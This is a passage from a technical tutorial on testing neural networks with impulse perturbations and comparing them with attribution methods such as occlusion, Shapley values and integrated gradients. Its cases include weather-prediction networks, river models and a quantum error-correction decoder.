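The comparison has weaknesses. Changing only the rain breaks its usual relation to temperature and sunshine, and Baste and colleagues used rain measured at one station instead of the catchment average. No measurements exist for these artificial storms. The hybrid's nearly proportional response comes from the way HBV releases water from its stores, so it reflects the designers' assumptions and may still be too weak. For the 201 days with their original rain, the LSTMs' typical error was smaller than the hybrid's (1.08 versus 1.22 mm a day). These weaknesses leave the exact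 shape of the correct response uncertain, but they don't affect the finding about the upper limit, which follows from the weights and from real floods.

### Four disturbances of a steady atmosphere

Weather networks have too many inputs to probe each one with its own impulse. Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2017, takes 69 values at each of about a million grid points. Probing them all would take about 72 million forward passes for a single baseline, and a spike at one grid point would not resemble real weather. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) instead used smooth perturbations thousands of kilometres wide.

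Their baseline was the average weather of a season, x̄. This average is not a resting state of the network, which would turn it into something else at the first step. Hakim and Masanam therefore measured that change and subtracted it at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is the network, x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and f is a steady disturbance, which is zero in most of the experiments. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, the state never changes, so any later departure from x̄ must come from the disturbance.

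For example, the one-number model N(x) = 0.9·x + 1 returns 5.5 for a baseline of 5, so the correction subtracts 0.5 from each output. Starting from a disturbed value of 6, the first step gives 6.4 − 0.5 = 5.9 and the second gives 6.31 − 0.5 = 5.81. The departures from the baseline, including the starting one, are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which is the trace of the linear recurrent rule with a coefficient of 0.9.

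Hakim and Masanam chose four experiments whose outcomes are well known from theory and observation.

| Disturbance | What physics predicts | What appeared in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics | Winds that converge near the heating, a pair of rotating flows to its west, and waves that spread towards the poles | All of these; the waves were stronger in the winter hemisphere and exceeded 100 m in height by day 20 |
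| A region of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter | A storm at the surface to its east, followed by a train of further highs and lows | A storm to the east by day 2, and a wave train that reached North America by day 4 |
| The same region, but limited to one level and with no matching wind or temperature | Air accelerates towards the low, then turns until it circles it | Wind nearly parallel to the pressure pattern after 6 hours |
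| A small low in the subtropical Atlantic in late summer | Growth into a hurricane if the low is strong enough and the air is moist | Growth only above about 5 hPa, and decay in dry air |

The third experiment is the hardest to explain by memorization of similar weather. For the Pacific storm and the hurricanes, Hakim and Masanam built the disturbances from patterns in real records, so each started with the winds and temperatures that normally accompany a low. Here they lowered only the height of one pressure surface, by up to 100 m, and left the air around it undisturbed, a combination that hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. The wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, turning clockwise as it should in the northern hemisphere. The low weakened from 100 m to 58 m as its energy passed into the wind. The timing was plausible, since a quarter turn of a Foucault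 pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours. The wind turned more slowly on the equator, where the Earth's rotation has little effect on horizontal winds.

Varying the strength of the Atlantic low, a form of amplitude sweep, showed how strong the low must be to grow. Stronger lows also took more northerly tracks, as theory predicts. A strong low that grew quickly in moist air decayed when its moisture was removed. The network does not compute the heat that condensing water releases, but it had learned the dependence of such storms on moist air.

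Hakim and Masanam found that local disturbances spread gradually at realistic speeds and that the patterns changed realistically. They had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in training prevented it. They concluded that the model encodes realistic physics in the cases they tested, and proposed using it to test scientific ideas quickly before running slower physics-based models.

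The agreement is mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam judged it against published results and did not run the same tests in a physics-based model, so none of the four experiments has an error score. They also had no untrained network as a control, which might have shown how much of the gradual spread comes from the architecture. But an untrained network is unlikely to reproduce the turning winds or the need for moisture, so those results are better evidence of learning than the gradual spread alone.

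### The butterfly effect

Small errors in the starting conditions of a weather forecast grow, and at their present size they double in about a day. Much smaller errors should grow far faster, because they quickly change where clouds and thunderstorms form, and the changes then spread to larger and larger weather systems. This faster growth of smaller errors, known as the butterfly effect, limits useful forecasts to about two weeks, however good the measurements.

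In *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig added tiny disturbances to Pangu-Weather's starting state and found no such burst of growth. They repeated the test in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) with five newer models: Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a network with a conventional calculation of air flow. They took five realistic error patterns for the weather of 26 June 2021, shrank them to 0.1% of their normal size, and ran each model from the five resulting starting states. The patterns cover the whole globe and all the starting variables, so they are also extended perturbations, although very weak.

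Selz and Craig measured the spread among the five runs by the variance of the wind about nine kilometres up. Their reference was the physics-based model ICON, run at a resolution of 2.5 km, which is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. ICON's spread grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. A spread that doubled once a day would grow by a factor of only 1.4 in that time.

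The networks' results depended partly on the hardware. Some networks showed faster growth on graphics processors (GPUs), which normally run them, than on ordinary processors (CPUs).

| Property | ICON | Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs | GraphCast and GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight fall | Faster, but from numerical noise |
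| Where the differences appear | Mainly where rain falls | Where normal forecast errors grow | Spread widely, with no close link to rain |
| Share of growth from air flowing outwards or inwards, as it does around thunderstorms | Over 50% | 30–40% | Varied, but under 50% |
| Limit on useful forecasts | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM; unclear for the others |

Selz and Craig derived the limits from a second set of runs, in which they varied the size of the initial errors from 100% to 0.1% and followed the forecasts for 45 days. In the models without noise, each halving of the initial error extended the forecast by about the same amount, so a small enough error would allow forecasts of any length.

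The models in the last column look better if the tester checks only the initial growth or the final limit. Selz and Craig rejected this interpretation because the differences appeared in the wrong places and came from the wrong kind of air flow. On a CPU, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost the fast growth completely, and the spread in GraphCast fell by a factor of about five. The fast growth probably comes from the low numerical precision these models use on GPUs, where rounding errors can be larger than the disturbance. GPUs can also give slightly different results when the same input is run again. A tester who uses tiny impulses therefore needs to run the undisturbed input at least twice and compare different hardware or precision before attributing any growth to the network's learned behaviour.

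Neither the size nor the design of the networks made a difference. ICON still showed a weaker form of the effect at a resolution of 80 km, where its forecasts are about as smooth as those of most of the networks, so a lack of fine detail cannot by itself explain the failure. Selz and Craig attribute it mainly to the training data, which are reconstructions of past weather. These contain errors about a thousand times larger than the 0.1% disturbances, so the networks cannot learn from them how such small differences develop. Most of the networks were also trained to minimise an average error. When the exact starting state is uncertain, the forecast that minimises this error is close to the average of the possible outcomes, which changes little if the starting state shifts slightly.

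### How one network can pass one test and fail the other

Hakim and Masanam found realistic physics in Pangu-Weather, while Selz and Craig found that it lacked a basic physical property of the atmosphere. Both findings can be right because the two teams used different disturbances and baselines and compared their results with different expectations.

| | Hakim and Masanam | Selz and Craig |
|---|---|---|
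| Amplitude | Up to 100 m in height or several hPa in pressure; weak heating, but applied for 20 days | 0.1% of normal errors in the starting conditions |
| Baseline | Smooth seasonal average, held steady | Real weather on a day with strong thunderstorms over North America |
| Expectation | The right shape, direction and speed of large weather patterns | Very fast growth from the scale of clouds |

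The later study also gives evidence that the findings are compatible. After about 48 hours, the spread in all the networks grew at nearly the same rate as in ICON. By then the differences had reached the scale of large weather systems, where Hakim and Masanam had found realistic behaviour. Tests with different initial errors support the same conclusion. When the initial error was between 100% and about 10% of its normal size, the early growth rate was roughly constant in both ICON and the noise-free networks. Below 10%, the growth rate increased in ICON but not in the noise-free networks.

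A constant growth rate means that the response is proportional to the disturbance, as in a linear system. Over the first 12 hours, the noise-free networks therefore behaved almost linearly at every amplitude that Selz and Craig tried. The comparison with ICON shows that this near-linear behaviour is an error, but a tester who had probed Pangu-Weather only with tiny disturbances could have taken it for a sign of reliability. Nobody can measure how such tiny differences grow in the real atmosphere, so calling the behaviour an error depends on trusting ICON's fine-scale simulation as the expected response.

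The error currently has little effect on everyday forecasts, because their starting conditions are off by far more than those in the butterfly test. Selz and Craig suggest that it could matter more in rare situations where small storms strongly affect the weather elsewhere. It matters most in research, where someone using Pangu-Weather to find out how far ahead weather is predictable would wrongly conclude that there is no limit. Hakim and Masanam's results do support using the model to explore how large disturbances develop.

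## Checking explanations computed on real data

An impulse map describes a network around a baseline, while an attribution explains one prediction on a real input. A tester can use either to check the other, but the two can disagree even when both are correct.

### Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Occlusion resets one input to its baseline value and measures how far the output falls:

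Oⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ set to x₀,ⱼ)

It takes N + 1 passes, like an impulse map, but starts from the real input instead of the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A player may add more to some teams than to others, so the method averages over all possible teams. For a network, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of input j is

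φⱼ = (1/N)·Σ_S [v(S with j) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) notes that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means the values add up to f(x) − f(x₀).

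Calculating Shapley values exactly for N inputs takes 2ᴺ passes through the network, so most people use SHAP, a family of approximations with its own software. KernelSHAP samples some of the sets of inputs and fits a regression to the results. DeepSHAP works backwards through the layers with modified rules for derivatives.

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline to the input and average the derivative along it:

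IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x₀,ⱼ)·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x₀ + α·(x − x₀)) dα

Averaging gradients along the path from a baseline to the input helps when the network is saturated at the input. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that the ordinary gradients of an LSTM language model were too small to interpret, while the integrated gradients added up to roughly the prediction score. In one example, the integrated gradients attributed the predicted word "than" to the preceding word, "more".

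The table shows the results of all three methods for the example network, f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ + 3·max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 1), at (1, 0, 1) with a baseline of zero. The network outputs 4 at this point and 0 at the baseline.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-impulse map | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |

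The Shapley values follow from four outputs: 0 at the baseline, 1 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₃ and 4 with both. Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₃ is absent and by 4 if it is present, an average of 2.5. Adding x₃ raises it by 0 if x₁ is absent and by 3 if it is present, an average of 1.5. For integrated gradients, both ReLUs are off along the first half of the line and on along the second half, so the average slopes are 2.5, 1 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the changes in the inputs (1, 0 and 1) gives the values in the table.

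Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ. At (2, 0, 1), where the output is 9, the Shapley values are 7.5, 0 and 1.5, but the integrated gradients are 7, 0 and 2. Both sets sum to 9, but the Shapley calculation switches inputs on one at a time, while the integrated gradients calculation raises them together.

### When an impulse map and an attribution must agree

For a linear network, f(x) = b + Σ wⱼ·xⱼ, the response to a unit impulse at position j is the weight wⱼ. All three attributions are

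wⱼ·(xⱼ − x₀,ⱼ)

so each is the unit response multiplied by the input's deviation from the baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this formula to compute integrated gradients for a linear classifier directly, although for a nonlinear network it needs a sum over 50 steps.

Even for a linear model, sensitivity and attribution can differ in sign. Suppose a model's river flow rises by 0.5 for each millimetre of rain, and the baseline is 3 mm. On a day with 20 mm, the attribution to rain is 0.5 × (20 − 3) = 8.5. On a dry day it is −1.5, although more rain always raises the flow. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units also differ, since sensitivity has units of output per unit of input and attribution has units of output. It illustrates the difference between sensitivity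 and attribution with the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). At x₁ = π/2, the slope with respect to x₁ is zero, but x₁ contributes 1 to the output relative to a baseline of zero.

A tester can remove these differences by using a matched impulse, whose amplitude is the input's actual deviation from the baseline, xⱼ − x₀,ⱼ. In any additive network, the response to each matched impulse equals all three attributions for that input. An additive network's output is a constant plus a separate function of each input, and these functions can be curved or have thresholds. If an attribution differs from the matched-impulse response, the difference must therefore come from an interaction between inputs or an error in the calculation.

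In the example network, the matched impulses have amplitudes of 1, 0 and 1, and the responses are 1, 0 and 0. The response for x₂ now agrees with its Shapley value, which is 0 because x₂ is at its baseline. The unit-impulse map gives x₂ a value of 1 because the output would rise if x₂ rose. For x₁ and x₃, the Shapley values still differ from the matched responses by 1.5 each, because they split the interaction of 3 that a paired impulse measures equally between the two inputs. Both results are correct. The intended rule, y = x₁ + x₂, has Shapley values of 1, 0 and 0 at this input, so here the attribution reveals a fault in the network that the unit-impulse map missed.

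The Shapley formula gives every size of set the same total weight, 1/N. The term for the empty set is the response to a matched impulse, and the term for the set of all the other inputs is the occlusion score. For x₁ in the example network, the averages for sets of size 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2.5 and 4. In a river model with 1,825 inputs, the impulse response would be one of 1,825 equally weighted averages, so an input can have a strong impulse response from the baseline and still have a small Shapley value.

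SHAP usually uses a sample of real inputs instead of a single baseline. To apply the matched impulse to this sample, the tester sets position j in every row to its value in the input being explained and averages the changes in output. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) calculates such an average for forecasting networks by replacing one past value in each real window of data. It repeats this for many replacement values to obtain a response curve for each delay.

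### A procedure for comparing them

1. Choose one output for both methods. For a classifier, log odds are usually better than probabilities.
2. Use the same baseline, or the same sample of baselines.
3. Compute the unit-impulse map, the responses to matched impulses and the attributions.
4. Check that the Shapley values or integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x₀). If the method samples at random, repeat it with another random seed and a larger sample to estimate its error.
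5. Compare the attributions with the matched responses, input by input and with their signs.
6. Where they differ by more than the estimated error, use occlusion and paired impulses to find the cause.

Testing inputs one at a time does not show whether attributions are right for groups of inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes Sensitivity-n, a check that resets n inputs together and compares the fall in output with the sum of their attributions. For each data sample, it tests 100 random groups of each size and reports the correlation between the two. Occlusion is exact for n = 1 by definition, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. In the example network, resetting x₁ and x₃ together lowers the output by 4, but their occlusion scores add up to 7.

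Comparing attributions across several networks requires a common scale. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) divides each network's attributions by their total size before averaging over seeds, so that a few networks with large values cannot dominate the average. But rescaling hides real differences in the size of the attributions, so the tester should do it only after the comparison in step 5.

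| Disagreement | What it may mean | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit response nonzero, attribution zero | The input equals its baseline value here | Matched impulse; an input with a different value |
| Unit response and attribution have opposite signs | The input is below its baseline value | Matched impulse |
| Matched response zero, attribution nonzero | Interaction; approximation error; a method that credits correlated inputs | Paired impulses; a larger sample; inspection of the weights |
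| Matched response nonzero, attribution near zero | Other inputs cancel or saturate the effect; a gradient has vanished | Occlusion; amplitude sweep around the real input |
| Both nonzero, but different in size | Interaction, or different baselines or output scales | Repeat with identical settings; paired impulses |
| Attributions do not add up to the change in output | Approximation error, or a method such as occlusion that has no such property | More samples or integration steps |

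The zero for x₂ is a common result with a baseline of zero. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that when binary inputs record whether something is present, this baseline gives every absent item a contribution of zero, even if its absence influenced the prediction. One remedy is a baseline as far as possible from the input. If x₂ can range from 0 to 1, a baseline of 1 for x₂ gives it a Shapley value of −1.

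Plotting attributions against input values can also help. In a linear model, the points for each input lie on a straight line whose slope is the unit response. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses departures from these lines to look for dependencies on past prices and trades that a linear model misses. Because DeepSHAP is approximate, a departure could also be an approximation error.

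### Attributions that credit the wrong inputs

Attributions are hard to check on a trained network because nobody knows the correct ones. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand. One network decided whether a string contained more a's than b's. Two others detected the letters of ab, bc, cd or dc in that order, even if other letters came between them. One of these kept counts, and the other simulated a finite-state machine. The fourth network predicted closing brackets. All four solved their tasks perfectly.

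Hao tested occlusion, integrated gradients and three other methods: saliency, which is the plain derivative; gradient × input, which multiplies that derivative by the input; and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards and divides it among the units in each layer. For the letter-pair task, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained, so a better method should require removing less of the string.

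| Method | Share removed, counting network | Share removed, state-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |

The best possible order removed 42.7%, and a random order removed 96.1%. Integrated gradients was close to the optimum on the counting network but little better than chance on the state-machine network, although the two networks give the same answers. All five methods failed on at least some of the networks, and Hao recommends being sceptical of such scores.

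Some of these failures come from what a method measures. In the string aacb, either a can form the pair ab, so removing just one changes nothing and occlusion correctly scores both as zero. Occlusion had a different problem in the state-machine network. Replacing a letter with zeros erased the hidden state, and the network treated the erased state as the start of a new string, so the test in effect removed all the earlier letters too.

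Single impulses would also fail on part of this task. One letter on an all-zero baseline can never complete a pair, so the counting network's impulse map would be blank. A tester would need impulses at two letters in the right order. Single impulses are enough for comparing a's with b's, because an a raises the score and a b lowers it.

More recently, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, tested SHAP on networks with connections known to be missing. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using units that send only on-or-off signals and weights that can take only two or three values, including zero. Some pixels had only zero-weight connections, and so no working connection to the rest of the network. The researchers counted a pixel as relevant if the magnitude of its SHAP value exceeded a fixed threshold. On average,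 47% of the pixels counted as relevant had only zero-weight connections. The share was 57% with a sample of 10,000 inputs, 46% with 100,000 and 37% with a million.

Exact Shapley values would be zero for all these pixels, because adding a disconnected input to any set leaves the output unchanged. The errors must therefore come from the approximation, which is consistent with their decline as samples get larger. The percentages depend on the threshold, since a higher one would exclude more small errors. They also may not apply to other kinds of network. An impulse test would give exactly zero for each disconnected pixel and would need only 785 passes for an image of 784 pixels. Some of the networks turn pixels into random pulses, so the tester would have to use the same random pulses in every pass.

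Changing the input directly can also show that an unexpected attribution score of zero is correct. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) compared integrated gradients with attributions based on setting single inputs of an LSTM that classified artificial sequences. The second method gave the third feature a score of zero. The researchers then replaced features in a million sequences. Replacing the first feature changed the network's prediction 1,956 times, replacing the second changed it 9 times, and replacing the third never changed it. These counts include only changes in the predicted class, so the third feature may still have smaller effects on the network's output.

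### Removing an input or changing it slightly

*Efficient neural decoding of self-location with a deep recurrent network* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2019) compared two sensitivity tests on an LSTM that estimated a rat's position from the activity of 63 brain cells. The network read the number of spikes from each cell in 100 overlapping time windows. In the knock-out test, the team set one cell's activity to zero throughout the validation data and measured the increase in error. In the gradient test, they averaged the derivative of the squared error with respect to each cell's spike counts.

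The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57. The largest reported disagreement was over cell 55. Removing it raised the mean error from 12.5 to 14.7 cm, more than removing any other cell, but the gradient test ranked it only 47th. This cell fired four times as often as any other, so removing it changed the input much more. As with rain and temperature in the river model, an input with a smaller effect per unit can have the larger effect overall. A unit response and an attribution differ in the same way in a linear network.

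Two features of the experiment limit what the correlation shows. For more than half of the cells, the knock-out increased the error by less than the variation between retrained networks, so the ranking of those cells may be largely due to chance. The gradient test also measured the change in error instead of the change in estimated position. The derivative of a squared error includes the error as a factor, so it is small wherever the estimate is already accurate, even if the estimate responds strongly to the cell. To compare these results with an impulse map, a tester should use the estimated position for both.

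### Impulses and SHAP on share-price volatility

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) applied Kronecker-delta inputs and SHAP to the same forecasting networks. The networks predicted the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) of S&P 500 shares from the previous 100 days. The team trained each combination of four architectures and three optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) with 13 seeds. The twelve combinations had similar average errors, between 0.575 and 0.591 of the target's variance, and a simple linear model did slightly better at 0.567.

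For the impulse test, Cortesi and colleagues set the input for one day to values between −4 and 4 standard deviations and held the other 99 days at their mean of zero. They plotted the output for every day and amplitude without subtracting the baseline, the output at amplitude zero. They computed SHAP values on held-out data, averaged the absolute values for each day, and scaled each network's profile so that all profiles had the same total.

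Both methods showed differences that did not appear in the error scores. In the convolutional networks, the optimizer changed how the response to the latest day curved and how strongly it damped large shocks. SHAP showed that recent days mattered most in all of these networks, but the importance of earlier days varied with the optimizer. LSTMs trained with the Muon optimizer gave noticeable weight to a band of days in the middle of the period, while those trained with Adam relied more on recent days.

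A further test makes it unlikely that these differences come only from random starting weights. The team trained networks with different optimizers but the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, their predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those of networks that shared an optimizer but started from different weights. The impulse surfaces come from one selected network per combination, so some of their details could still be due to chance.

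Cortesi and colleagues did not measure how closely the impulse responses agree with the SHAP values. To do so, they could look up the matched response for every day of each held-out example on the impulse surface, average the absolute responses, and scale them like the SHAP profile. If the baselines were the same and the SHAP estimates were accurate, any remaining difference would indicate interactions between days. Such interactions may matter here because volatility usually stays high or low for many days.

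Cortesi and colleagues first applied DeepSHAP to the transformers, but its values failed to add up to the predictions, and the software warned of an unsupported layer. They switched to KernelSHAP, which nearly guarantees the right total by construction. Because a correct total was no longer a sufficient check, they repeated the calculation with a different random seed and with twice as many sampled sets. The total difference between the scaled profiles was at most 0.034, below their limit of 0.05, and the ten most important days stayed the same.

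### Placing every possible fault in a quantum circuit

*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (Bödeker, Kusters and Müller, 2025) compares Shapley values with an exhaustive test of single faults. The paper studies the Steane code, which protects a quantum computer's information by spreading it over seven physical qubits. Repeated measurements produce a syndrome, a set of bits that reveals errors without disturbing the stored information. A decoder uses these bits to determine whether the stored value has flipped. Some single faults, called hook errors, spread to two of the seven qubits, and extra "flag" bits indicate them. A fault-tolerant decoder for this code must correct every possible single fault.

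Bödeker and colleagues used an LSTM decoder that read the syndrome changes and flags round by round. They used DeepSHAP to estimate each bit's Shapley value in simulated noisy runs, then measured how strongly each flag's Shapley values correlated with those of each syndrome bit. Physics determines which pairs of bits indicate a hook error, so these pairs should have the strongest correlations. Separately, a program placed each possible single fault in two rounds of measurement and checked whether the decoder recovered the stored value.

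For roughly the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the decoder always chose no correction. It failed on about 4% of single faults, the share that flips the stored value when left uncorrected, so its 96% success rate was not evidence of learning. By epoch 27 it corrected all single faults. The correlations for hook errors began to diverge from those for other pairs when the failure rate started to fall, and levelled off above 0.25 at around epoch 30. The decoder's error rate kept falling after that as it learned to correct some double faults.

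The agreement in timing supports using Shapley correlations as a sign that a decoder has learned fault tolerance, though it was seen in a single training run. Bödeker and colleagues suggest using these correlations in laboratory experiments, where researchers cannot control where every fault occurs.

The exhaustive test resembles impulse probing, but it applies the impulse to the causes of the input rather than to the input itself. One fault can switch on several input bits, such as a flag and a syndrome bit. Because each pattern comes from a fault, the real device could produce it, and the test includes the combinations of bits that matter most. An impulse at a single bit could miss these combinations or create a pattern that no single fault produces. However, the exhaustive test records only whether the final decision is right, so it cannot show which bits the network used or how strongly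 it responded to them.

Bödeker and colleagues also trained a network with two outputs, one for bit flips and one for phase flips, hoping it would make better use of errors that cause both. It performed worse than the single-output networks, which still gave a benefit at about twice the physical error rate. The team found a possible reason in the Shapley values, which showed raised correlations between the bit-flip output and certain pairs of bits from consecutive rounds. These pairs indicate hook errors that cause phase flips but carry no special information about bit flips, so the team takes the correlations as a sign that the bit-flip output was wrongly using the logic for phase flips.

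The two-output network was still fault-tolerant, so checking only whether it corrects every single fault would not reveal this malfunction. But the evidence from Shapley values is indirect, because two bits that often switch on together can have correlated Shapley values even if the network treats them separately. A paired impulse at the two bits would test directly whether they interact in the bit-flip output.
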